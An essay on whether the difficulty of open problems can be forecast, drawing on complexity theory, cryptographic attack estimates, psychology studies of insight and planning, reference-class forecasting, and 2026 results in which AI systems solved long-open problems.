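In 1979 Leslie Valiant showed that computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Lipton (2011) explains in *Valiant's Permanent Contributions* that complexity theorists could therefore have guessed Szegő's result without his proof, since a sign rule would have given them an implausibly fast way to solve every NP problem. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that a rule could work even if its choice of signs depended on all the numbers.

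This evidence is limited because a reduction shows only that one problem is at least as hard as another. If people are wrong about the difficulty of the first problem in a chain of reductions, they may be wrong about every later one.

### Two hypotheses that supported many others

In October 2026 this happened to two problems at once. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n integers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, but sorting the list first allows a search that takes about n². All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points on a map with n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers widely believed that no method could lower the exponent of 2 for 3SUM or 3 for APSP by any fixed amount, however small.

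They then used these two beliefs to judge many other problems. Chan, Williams and Xu (2022) trace this use of 3SUM to computational geometry, and of APSP to work on graph algorithms from the early 2000s. One of the geometry problems asks whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. As MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) explains, a method with an exponent below 2 for any such "3SUM-hard" problem would also give one for 3SUM. Researchers who failed to find a faster method for one of these problems could therefore cite 3SUM as a reason to stop looking.

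The evidence for the hypotheses was much weaker. Around 2024, Gasarch wrote down the reasons for believing the 3SUM hypothesis. They appeared in Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, after the hypothesis had been disproved. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and Gasarch thought there wasn't one. P ≠ NP is supported by a theorem that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for *every* problem in NP. Gasarch regretted that 3SUM had nothing like it. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to have fast methods exactly if 3SUM does.

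Researchers had a warning in 2014, when Grønlund and Pettie's *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles* refuted the strictest version of the 3SUM hypothesis, that n² steps are optimal, by presenting slightly faster methods. The paper also showed that about n^1.5 steps are enough if only comparisons between numbers are counted. Researchers kept the weaker version, which allowed small savings as long as the exponent stayed at 2.

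Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted that version too, using a proof that an Anthropic model had found. They lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the one for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Both results came from one new algorithm for multiplying long, thin grids of numbers when only some entries in the answer are needed. Earlier reductions had connected both problems to a third, Exact Triangle, so a fast enough method for that problem would refute both hypotheses.

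Some researchers had tried to be more careful by assuming only that at least one of three hypotheses was true, since it seemed unlikely that experts on geometry, graphs and logic had all missed something. But later in October an OpenAI model refuted the third as well, the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

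Fortnow had been fairly careful about this hypothesis. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2016) says that nobody can be completely confident in it or in another assumption, the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists are unlikely to disprove either in the near future. The unique games conjecture was the first of the two to be settled, when an OpenAI model proved it in October 2026.

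### The cost of a task and the difficulty of a question about it

For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, so "about n² steps" is still an excellent estimate of the computation 3SUM needs. But the experts were wrong about whether anyone would find a method with a lower exponent.

The amount of computation a task needs is different from the difficulty of establishing how much it needs. An ordinary laptop can solve 3SUM for a hundred thousand numbers in seconds, yet whether 2 is the best possible exponent in its running time stayed open for decades. By contrast, the number of steps needed to compute perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, and mathematicians had proved this by 1981.

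Estimates based only on the theoretical worst case can also greatly overstate how much computation a task takes in practice. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, points out that the best-known methods for satisfiability take exponential time in the worst case, yet industry relies on them. The largest travelling-salesman problems that people can solve exactly have grown about a thousandfold since the early 1970s.

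Fortnow argues that P versus NP is hard partly because a proof that P and NP differ must show that infinitely many possible algorithms all fail, including strange ones that don't seem to search for anything. A commenter on the June post replied that Turing also ruled out infinitely many algorithms when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, and his proof is short. Another commenter answered that it is easier to show that no algorithm works at all than to show that none works quickly.

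The second commenter may well be right, but the number of cases alone is weak evidence of difficulty. One argument can cover infinitely many cases if they share the right property, and before a proof exists it is hard to tell whether they do.

### Barrier results and natural proofs

Barrier results are better evidence that P versus NP is hard. The most famous comes from *Natural Proofs* (1994), in which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich examined how mathematicians had been proving that certain tasks need large circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any fast algorithm can be turned into a family of small circuits, so proving that some NP problem has no small circuits would show that P and NP differ.

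To prove such a thing, a mathematician can look for a property that the NP problem has but that no task with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich noticed that the properties in nearly all the existing proofs shared two other features. They were common, meaning that a reasonable share of all possible tasks had them. They were also checkable, meaning that a computer given the complete table of a task's answers could test for the property in a time not much longer than it takes to read the table. Razborov and Rudich called proofs of this kind natural, and argued roughly as follows:

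1. Suppose a natural proof shows that some NP problem has no small circuits.
2. The property it uses is common, so a table of random answers has a reasonable chance of having it.
3. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits, each with a secret key built in, produce tables that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones.
4. These tables come from small circuits, so they never have the property.
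5. A computer could therefore tell them apart from random tables by checking for the property.
6. So if the cryptographers are right, there is no such natural proof.

This result gives the strongest possible lower bound on the difficulty of using natural proofs, since no amount of effort will make them work, but it gives no bound for other methods. It raises a reasonable person's estimate of the total difficulty mainly because natural proofs included almost everything that had worked on circuits before.

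The argument also depends on step 3, which is an unproved belief about difficulty. The refutations of October 2026 don't undermine that belief, because the new algorithm for satisfiability still takes nearly exponential time and the barrier only requires codes that resist much shorter attacks.

Researchers have found arguments that avoid an older barrier. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that methods which treat algorithms as black boxes, running them without looking inside, cannot settle P versus NP. Around 1990 researchers proved a major theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, with an argument that does look inside. The 1975 result still held, and black-box methods could not have proved the new theorem either, but other methods had been possible all along. A barrier result may even reduce the effort a problem takes, because researchers can drop the approaches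 it rules out.

### Partial results

When a problem has a measurable goal, people can record how close they have come and how fast they are getting closer. They could then extrapolate from that record to an absolute estimate of the problem's difficulty, which few other kinds of evidence allow.

Matrix multiplication has one of the best records of this kind. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since 1969. In the table, the main improvements up to August 2026 come from Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, and the October result comes from Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *Open No More*.

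| Date | Exponent | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | School method |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2012 | 2.37286 | Vassilevska Williams |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | An OpenAI model |

The exponent fell by about 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken at least nine hundred years, but it took two months.

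The slow progress measured how much researchers could still get out of one family of methods, and was weak evidence of how far a different approach might go. Extrapolation can also be too optimistic. Someone who saw the exponent fall from 2.807 to 2.376 in 21 years might have expected it to get close to 2, the lowest possible value, by about 2010.

Gasarch also considered whether the number looked tidy. He thought 2.371177 was too ugly to be the final answer, while 2.25 was pretty enough that it might be. In November an OpenAI model proved that 2.25 is optimal for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations. His hunch about the value was good, but he had no idea how hard it would be to confirm. In Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, he says it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

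People have also wrongly taken a tidy number as a sign that a result could not be improved. In 1976 two researchers independently found a fast method for a version of the travelling-salesman problem that never gives a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was the best possible ratio and tried to prove it. In 2020 a new method lowered the ratio by an amount that starts with 35 zeros after the decimal point.

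### Solved relatives and slow methods

Comparing an open problem with a similar solved one can suggest which is harder, and comparing it with several may give a rough estimate of its difficulty. But it is hard to know which similarities matter. The formulas for the determinant and the permanent of a matrix differ only in some minus signs, but the determinant is easy to compute and the permanent seems to be extremely hard.

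Special cases can mislead in the same way. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved it for n = 3, 4, 5 and 7 by 1839, and by 1993 they had used computers to check every exponent up to four million. These results were evidence that the theorem was true, but they gave little indication of how much effort a general proof would take. Andrew Wiles completed that proof in 1994 using methods from another part of number theory.

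A slow method that is sure to solve a problem sets an upper bound on its difficulty. No later discovery can overturn that bound, though it may be as useless for planning as the one for R(5,5). Many open questions, including P versus NP, have no known method that is certain to end with an answer.

### What experts said about VP versus VNP

In the late 1970s Valiant proposed VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The problem is, in effect, whether any method can compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no such method exists.

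Experts had often compared the difficulty of the two questions before then. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *VP ≠ VNP*, Valiant suggested that an algebraic approach might be easier. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove That Certain Problems Are Truly Hard*, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka expects the same because problems in VNP are even harder than those in NP, so "proving that it's hard should be easier." *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives a different reason, which is that algebra offers rich structures to work with. The Quanta article adds that researchers had made much more progress on the algebraic question.

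These estimates ranked the problems by difficulty but did not predict when any of them would be solved. The ranking was correct in the sense that the algebraic question was solved first. The estimates were also based on specific reasons, unlike many opinions about difficulty.

Ketan Mulmuley came closest to giving an absolute estimate. Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni founded geometric complexity theory, a programme to attack P versus NP with advanced geometry, starting with the permanent and the determinant. Mulmuley thought that settling P versus NP this way might take about a hundred years. That estimate did not cover VP versus VNP, so the new proofs don't refute it. But anyone who expected even the first stage to require decades of new geometry was wrong, because Anthropic's proof uses almost none.

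The latest partial results didn't show that a proof was near either. In a comment on Aaronson's post of August 2026, another reader noted that the argument behind OpenAI's new bound would work equally well for some polynomials that are easy to compute, so it was unlikely to lead to a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The criticism of that argument was fair, but within four months two AI systems had found another route.

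The size of the jump is easy to see from the exponents. The bound in August was only slightly above n². Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant c. Since n equals 2^(log n) with logarithms to base 2, this is the same as

n^(c · (log n)^(1/3)).

The exponent now grows very slowly with n, but it eventually passes every fixed number. If c were 1, it would reach 10 only for grids with 2^1000 rows.

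It is less clear whether human experts could have done this with the tools they had. Fortnow describes the main ingredients as a variant of a theory by Strassen, an argument about ranks, and diagonalization, which dates from the nineteenth century. But Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques (quoted in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*; Zhang 2026). Both may be right, since a new combination of old ideas can be very hard to find. If so, counting the available tools is a poor way to estimate difficulty.

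Fortnow did not change his forecast for P versus NP. He argues that the new proof concerns arithmetic and gives no way to handle the full power of ordinary computation. In December he compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. If so, anyone sure that AI won't settle the question would also have to be sure that human mathematicians wouldn't settle it in hundreds of years. Patrick disputes the date Fortnow infers from the problem's difficulty, but not his reasons for thinking the problem is hard.

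### Cryptography

Cryptographers have more at stake than most people when they judge a problem's difficulty, because they protect bank transfers and state secrets with problems that they believe nobody can solve in time. They test this belief by publishing their designs and inviting experts to attack them, and they choose keys long enough to leave a safety margin. A scheme that survives has therefore faced more deliberate attempts than most open problems have.

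Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the computation needed to break a cryptographic scheme. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound for the schemes in common use, so "secure" usually means that the best published attack would take too long.

A famous estimate of this kind concerns RSA-129, a 129-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Martin Gardner printed it in *Scientific American* in August 1977, with a message encrypted by the new RSA method and a $100 prize for anyone who could read it. Ronald Rivest, one of the method's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a team led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. The work had taken eight months on about 1,600 machines contributed by some 600 volunteers.

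People often tell this story to show that such estimates are worthless, but they usually leave out a second estimate. In 1978 Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the paper that introduced RSA to other researchers. It gave an approximate formula for the number of operations needed to factor a number n with a method due to Richard Schroeppel:

e^√(ln n · ln ln n)

For RSA-129, this comes to about 6 × 10^17 operations, or roughly 20,000 years on a machine that performs a million operations per second. The team that factored the number in 1994 used about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions per second.

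The match is partly luck, since an operation in the formula is not the same as an instruction, and the team used a newer method. Still, the 1978 formula gave roughly the right amount of computation sixteen years in advance. It was based on a much better method than the one behind the estimate in the quadrillions. To predict the date, someone would also have had to foresee faster computers and volunteers connecting them over the internet.

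Expert review recently missed a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate to become a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of review when, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. An AI model working with one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

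Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces the expected number of steps in an attack from 2^128 to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The two years of review had given a real lower bound on the effort human experts would need to find such an attack, but a different kind of solver found it in less than three days.

On the other hand, nobody was using HAWK yet. The review period was meant to find this kind of mistake before anyone relied on the scheme, so the review process worked even though the estimate was wrong.

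### Hilbert, Rutherford and Wright

Stories about great experts who misjudged a problem are popular in debates about AGI. David Hilbert, for example, is said to have ranked three problems in a lecture around 1920. He expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his own lifetime, and thought the youngest people in the audience might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. But he said nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

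The problems were solved in the opposite order. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof for 2 to the power √2 in 1930, Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until November 2026, when AI helped to prove it. The story comes from the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience, and Constance Reid included it in her biography *Hilbert* (1970). Siegel had worked on the transcendence problem himself, so he had good reason to remember that part of the lecture, and perhaps to make it more dramatic.

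Ernest Rutherford's mistake is better documented. In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in London. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), it annoyed him, and he soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released from one atom set off reactions in others. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

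Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Firing charged particles at atoms uses far more energy than it releases, because nearly all the particles miss. Szilard saw that a chain reaction might get around this objection, but he didn't know which element would sustain one, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. He couldn't have said in advance how long the search would take.

Wilbur Wright misjudged how difficult flight would be. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. He had made the prediction after a disappointing summer of glider trials, in which the wings produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. That autumn they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that the failures came from errors in the data they had relied on, which they could fix within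 months.

Experts have been too optimistic as well. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion power within two decades. No fusion power station was running by 1975, or by 2025.

Stories like these are poor evidence of how often experts are wrong. People remember Wright's prediction of fifty years because he flew two years later. If he had said "a few years", nobody would quote him. Nor do people quote the researchers who correctly said that a problem would take a long time and whose problems are still open.

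A fairer test would choose a set of problems first and then look up every forecast about them, including the dull ones. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) took a more systematic approach of this kind to algorithms. It started from Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's finding that improvements to the best algorithms had been steadily decreasing. This was a much better basis for judgment than a few anecdotes, but it would still have given no hint of what happened in October 2026.

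## How well people predict what they have not yet solved

Psychologists have tested how well people judge difficulty by collecting forecasts for a set of problems before anyone starts on them, then counting all the results.

### Algebra and riddles

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) compared students' forecasts for two kinds of problem. Some were exercises from a high-school algebra textbook. The others were riddles that psychologists call insight problems, because solving them depends on seeing them in a new way. In one riddle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the student has to say when they covered half of it. The answer is day 59, because the lilies double on the last day, but many people answer day 30 or start calculating from day 1.

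In the second of two experiments, each student looked through problems of one kind until they had five that they couldn't answer immediately. They ranked the five by how likely they thought they were to solve each in four minutes, starting with the most likely, and gave a probability for each. Then they tried to solve them, and repeated the whole procedure with the other kind. The analysis required students to have solved at least one problem of each kind and failed at least one of each, and 48 of the 73 students had.

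Metcalfe and Wiebe scored the rankings with a measure called gamma, which pairs each problem a student solved with each one they didn't. A pair is right if the student had ranked the solved problem as the one they were more likely to solve. Gamma is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0 on average. For example, if a student solves only the problems they ranked first and third out of five, five of the six pairs are right and one is wrong, because they ranked the unsolved second problem above the solved third. Gamma is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

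| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gamma, student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Mean gamma, ranking by all students' success rates | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Share students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |

A gamma of 0.40 means that students put about 70% of the algebra pairs in the right order. For the insight problems they managed about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With only five problems per student, however, that result is compatible with a true gamma anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. When Metcalfe and Wiebe used the stated probabilities instead of the rankings, gamma for the insight problems was 0.15. The students may have had a slight ability to predict which insight problems they would solve, but it was clearly less than they thought.

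The participants overestimated how well they would do on both kinds of problem. The overestimate was larger for the riddles, but Metcalfe and Wiebe describe the evidence for that difference as fairly weak.

The second row of the table matters most for the claim that difficulty is unknowable. Metcalfe and Wiebe also ranked the problems by how many students solved each one, and used that ranking to predict each student's results. Its predictions were better than the students' own forecasts for algebra, and far better for the riddles. (Each student's own result counted for about 2% of the ranking, which helped it slightly.) Some riddles were therefore consistently harder than others, although the students couldn't tell which before trying them. An experimenter who knew nothing about a student could predict which riddles that student would solve, provided that other people had already tried them.

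### Feeling close to a solution

Every 15 seconds while they worked, the students also marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from "cold" to "hot". These warmth ratings tended to rise gradually on the algebra problems but mostly stayed low on the insight problems until the student had the answer. The first experiment compared riddles with puzzles that people solve in many steps, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs, and gave a similar but weaker result.

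In an earlier experiment, Metcalfe found that warmth tended to rise more steadily before wrong answers to insight problems than before right ones. Perhaps people who were about to give a wrong answer were gradually convincing themselves that it was right.

If some research problems are like these riddles, a team that feels no closer to a solution than it did last year has learned little about how far away the solution is. Steady progress would also be weak evidence that the solution is near, because it can lead to a wrong answer.

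However, nobody can easily tell in advance whether a research problem is of this kind. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their criterion for choosing insight problems was not well defined, and they mostly followed earlier authors. They proposed to define insight by the warmth ratings, so that a problem would count as an insight problem for anyone whose ratings stayed flat and then jumped. That definition makes it trivially true that people don't feel the solution to an insight problem coming, and it means we can't classify a problem until it has been solved.

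### Is insight in the problem or the solver?

Riddles and algebra differ in many ways besides insight, so later researchers tried to compare solutions with and without insight to the same problems. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed 51 students short videos of magic tricks and asked how the magician did each trick. After each attempt, the students said whether the answer came in a sudden "Aha!" moment.

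The Aha! answers were correct more often than the others (57% against 37%), but the warmth ratings didn't differ between the two groups. Excluding the last rating before the answer, warmth rose by an average of about 3 points out of 100 before Aha! answers and by less than 1 point before the others. So the students hardly felt any of their solutions coming, including those they said they had worked out step by step.

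This is fairly weak evidence against a sharp division between predictable and unpredictable problems. Hedne and colleagues had to leave out 70% of attempts because they had too few warmth ratings to analyse. Their students could also guess with low confidence, whereas those in the 1987 study had to be sure of an answer before giving it.

In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) ran three experiments with riddles, logic puzzles and word puzzles. Students reported stronger Aha! feelings on the riddles, as expected from the traditional labels, but they solved some riddles without any such feeling and some logic puzzles with one. The lily problem requires insight only from someone who misreads it at first, since a person who immediately thinks about the last day just answers it. A puzzle about finding the heavy coins among four might likewise be routine for an experienced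 solver but require insight from a beginner.

Aha! moments don't require a difficult problem. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) found that students also reported them when listing things such as fruits or green objects, and that these were about as strong as those they had solving word puzzles.

Whether a step needs insight depends partly on what the people trying it already know, and the solver's surprise is weak evidence of what an observer could have predicted. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that the difficulty of AGI is unknowable from the claims that AGI needs an insight and that insights are unpredictable.

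### First impressions

People can judge the difficulty of some problems after a few seconds. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024), Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues gave 160 people picture-like word puzzles. For example, the Russian word for "knowledge" with a gap in the middle stands for "a gap in one's knowledge". After five seconds, participants rated each puzzle's difficulty from 1 to 7.

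Among the puzzles people had not solved by then, the average difficulty rating was about 4 for those they went on to solve, 5 for those they got wrong and 5.5 for those they couldn't answer. The ratings also predicted how long a correct solution would take. Each extra point of rated difficulty went with about 2.5 more seconds when the solution came without an Aha! feeling, and about 1.9 more when the feeling was strongest. Predictions were somewhat less accurate for sudden solutions, but still far better than chance.

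These puzzles also require people to look at familiar words in a new way, so the result seems to conflict with the near-zero gamma of 1987. More data may explain the difference, since each person attempted 55 puzzles instead of five. Five seconds is also a substantial start on a 25-second puzzle, and a problem may be much easier to judge after trying it for a while than after just reading it.

Judging whether a problem has a solution at all is a different task, and people seem to be worse at it. Lauterman and Ackerman (2024), in *Initial judgment of solvability*, showed people visual pattern puzzles and word puzzles, half of which had no solution. They told some participants that a third of the puzzles were solvable and others that two thirds were. This affected people's quick judgments of whether a puzzle was solvable, as did surface features such as how easily they could name the shapes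 in a pattern. These judgments helped predict how people's later attempts would go on the visual puzzles, but not on the word puzzles.

In a 2019 study, the same researchers made some visual puzzles unsolvable by swapping pieces. People tended to call the hard puzzles unsolvable and the easy ones solvable, whether or not pieces had been swapped, so they were mistaking difficulty for impossibility. They also spent longer on the puzzles they had first judged solvable. If researchers behave similarly, a problem that looks hopeless at first may stay open because few people work on it.

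### The planning fallacy

A person planning a project usually knows how to do the work and only has to predict how long it will take, but people still tend to be too optimistic. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In an often-cited example, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected in 1957 to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

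In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their final-year theses to predict when they would submit them. The students also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| | Average days from the survey |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went well | 27.4 |
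| Best estimate | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only 30% of the students finished by the date of their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate how late the students were, because they leave out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

The forecasts were nevertheless quite informative. Students who predicted a longer time usually took longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The best estimates were too short on average, and multiplying each by 1.6 would have made the average about right. However, we know that figure only because Buehler and colleagues recorded how long the students took.

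For ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, the correlations were weaker, at 0.36 for schoolwork and 0.48 for other tasks. The students took nearly twice as long as they had predicted. On average, they were 74% certain that they would finish their schoolwork on time, but they finished 37% of it on time. Deadlines explained much of the actual timing, so these results should be applied with caution to research, where no one sets a deadline for proving a conjecture.

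Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while making predictions. About 71% of the students' thoughts concerned plans for the task, and only 7% concerned past experiences. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction. Observers who predicted other people's completion times used past experience more, but were too pessimistic.

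This correction can work even when the tasks are not closely similar. A student who tends to start essays late will tend to do so on a new subject too. But people find it hard to decide which past tasks are similar enough, and they tend to explain away earlier delays as one-off bad luck. A researcher who has never worked on a similar problem can still correct for their own habits, but has no record from which to judge the difficulty of the problem itself.

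### Software projects

Software is a better comparison for research than essays are, since programmers often build something that doesn't quite exist yet. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60–80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with average overruns of 30–40%. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported an average cost overrun of 89%, far above the other surveys' figures.

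Practice doesn't seem to have made estimates of software development effort much more accurate. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports that the average overrun was around 30% and that accuracy had changed little since the 1980s. Most organisations still relied on expert judgment, despite a great deal of research on formal models.

An overrun of 30% is modest compared with the errors people worry about in science. A manager could add 30% to every estimate, though some projects would still run far over. The Global Priorities Project claimed that nobody knows the difficulty of fusion to within a factor of ten. If that is right, adding 30% would barely change the estimate.

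Software estimates are this good partly because most new programs resemble old ones. Programmers have built many online shops, and the next one will mostly use parts that already work. Surveys of commercial projects also leave out many of the hardest software problems, because few customers will sign a contract for a program nobody knows how to write.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting is a more formal way to use past cases. In the basic method, described in PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, forecasters collect similar projects, work out the probability distribution of their costs or durations, and compare the new project with that distribution.

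For example, a government can adjust a railway's cost estimate without knowing what will go wrong. Suppose engineers estimate $100 million, and ten earlier railways overran their estimates by 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90%. The average overrun is 40%, so the expected cost is $140 million. Eight of the ten overran by 60% or less, so a government that wants about an 80% chance of staying within budget should set aside $160 million.

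*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles on the method published between 2001 and 2025. The results were mostly positive, and the UK government now requires the method for transport projects it sponsors. In past research, average cost overruns were 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. The information technology figure is more than twice Jørgensen's average for software. The two averages come from different samples and may not measure the same thing, but a forecaster would get very different budgets for the same project depending on which one they used.

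Batselier and Vanhoucke, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, found that the method beat other techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that a narrower class of past projects gives more accurate forecasts but contains fewer projects, which makes the results less reliable. For example, a class of all roads would have plenty of data but mix motorways with village streets, while a class of mountain roads with two tunnels might contain only three cases.

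More realistic estimates don't always lead to better decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using it would have prevented some bad dams but also some good ones, and wouldn't have improved the economic results overall.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who did much to develop the method, argues that it helps most with "nonroutine" projects, by which he means projects that the managers in a particular place or organisation have never attempted before. For example, a city building its first metro can learn from a hundred other cities. His argument does not imply that the method suits research that nobody has attempted before.

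Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) recommend reference-class forecasting as part of estimating the cost of fusion power plants. Records of other large plants are probably quite useful for predicting construction delays and rising costs, but much less useful for predicting how long physicists will need to discover how to make an economical reactor possible, because none of those plants depended on that discovery.

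### Language models predicting their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models could predict their success at tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they worked, so starting a task did not reliably improve their predictions.

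Models also struggle to judge what humans will find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find exam questions in subjects including medicine and mathematics. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Being good at answering the questions often made a model worse at estimating their difficulty for students, and telling it to imagine being a weaker student didn't solve the problem.

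Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what the best models can do now. But there is no obvious reason why models that are good at solving problems should be equally good at judging how hard they are. Human teachers also have trouble remembering what it was like not to understand something.

### Puzzles, projects and open problems

The experimenters knew the answers to all the riddles, rebuses and magic tricks in these experiments, and the students were writing theses of a kind that thousands of other students had finished. A research problem, though, may have no known answer and no close precedent.

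In the 1987 experiment, the best predictor of whether a student would solve a riddle was the share of other students who had solved it. For open problems that share is always zero, so researchers can't use it to compare their difficulty and have to use weaker substitutes, such as the number of serious attempts or the opinions of people who know the field. Mathematicians' ratings of open problems, made before AI systems solved some of them, provide a more direct test of those opinions.

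Forecasting research *results* is a little closer to estimating the difficulty of an unsolved problem. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction platform from 2020 to 2024. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be large. As with the students' theses, people ranked the cases better than they judged their absolute size. But the researchers had already designed these studies and knew how to carry them out, so forecasters only had to predict the findings, not how many years it would take to learn how to run the studies.

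## Open mathematical problems rated before AI solved them

Mathematicians had rated the difficulty of many open problems before AI systems solved some of them in 2025 and 2026, so we can compare the ratings with the results. In an ideal test, experts would rate a large set of problems, one solver would attempt each problem with the same budget, and the ratings would not change afterwards. No real test meets all of these conditions, but several meet some.

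### How mathematicians rated the problems

The oldest ratings are Erdős's cash prizes. He offered $500 for the first problem in Bloom's database and $5,000 for the third, which is about whether certain sets of whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length. The prizes reflect importance as well as difficulty, so it is hard to say what would make one a wrong rating.

In 2026 Bloom selected 68 conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) run by the research organisation Epoch AI. He chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting among the 652 still open in his database. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this a "very personal and subjective judgement". It agrees only partly with Erdős's own judgement, as reflected in his prizes. Many of the chosen problems carry large prizes, but many carry none, and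 Bloom left out some that do. Inclusion is the only rating, and it means that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

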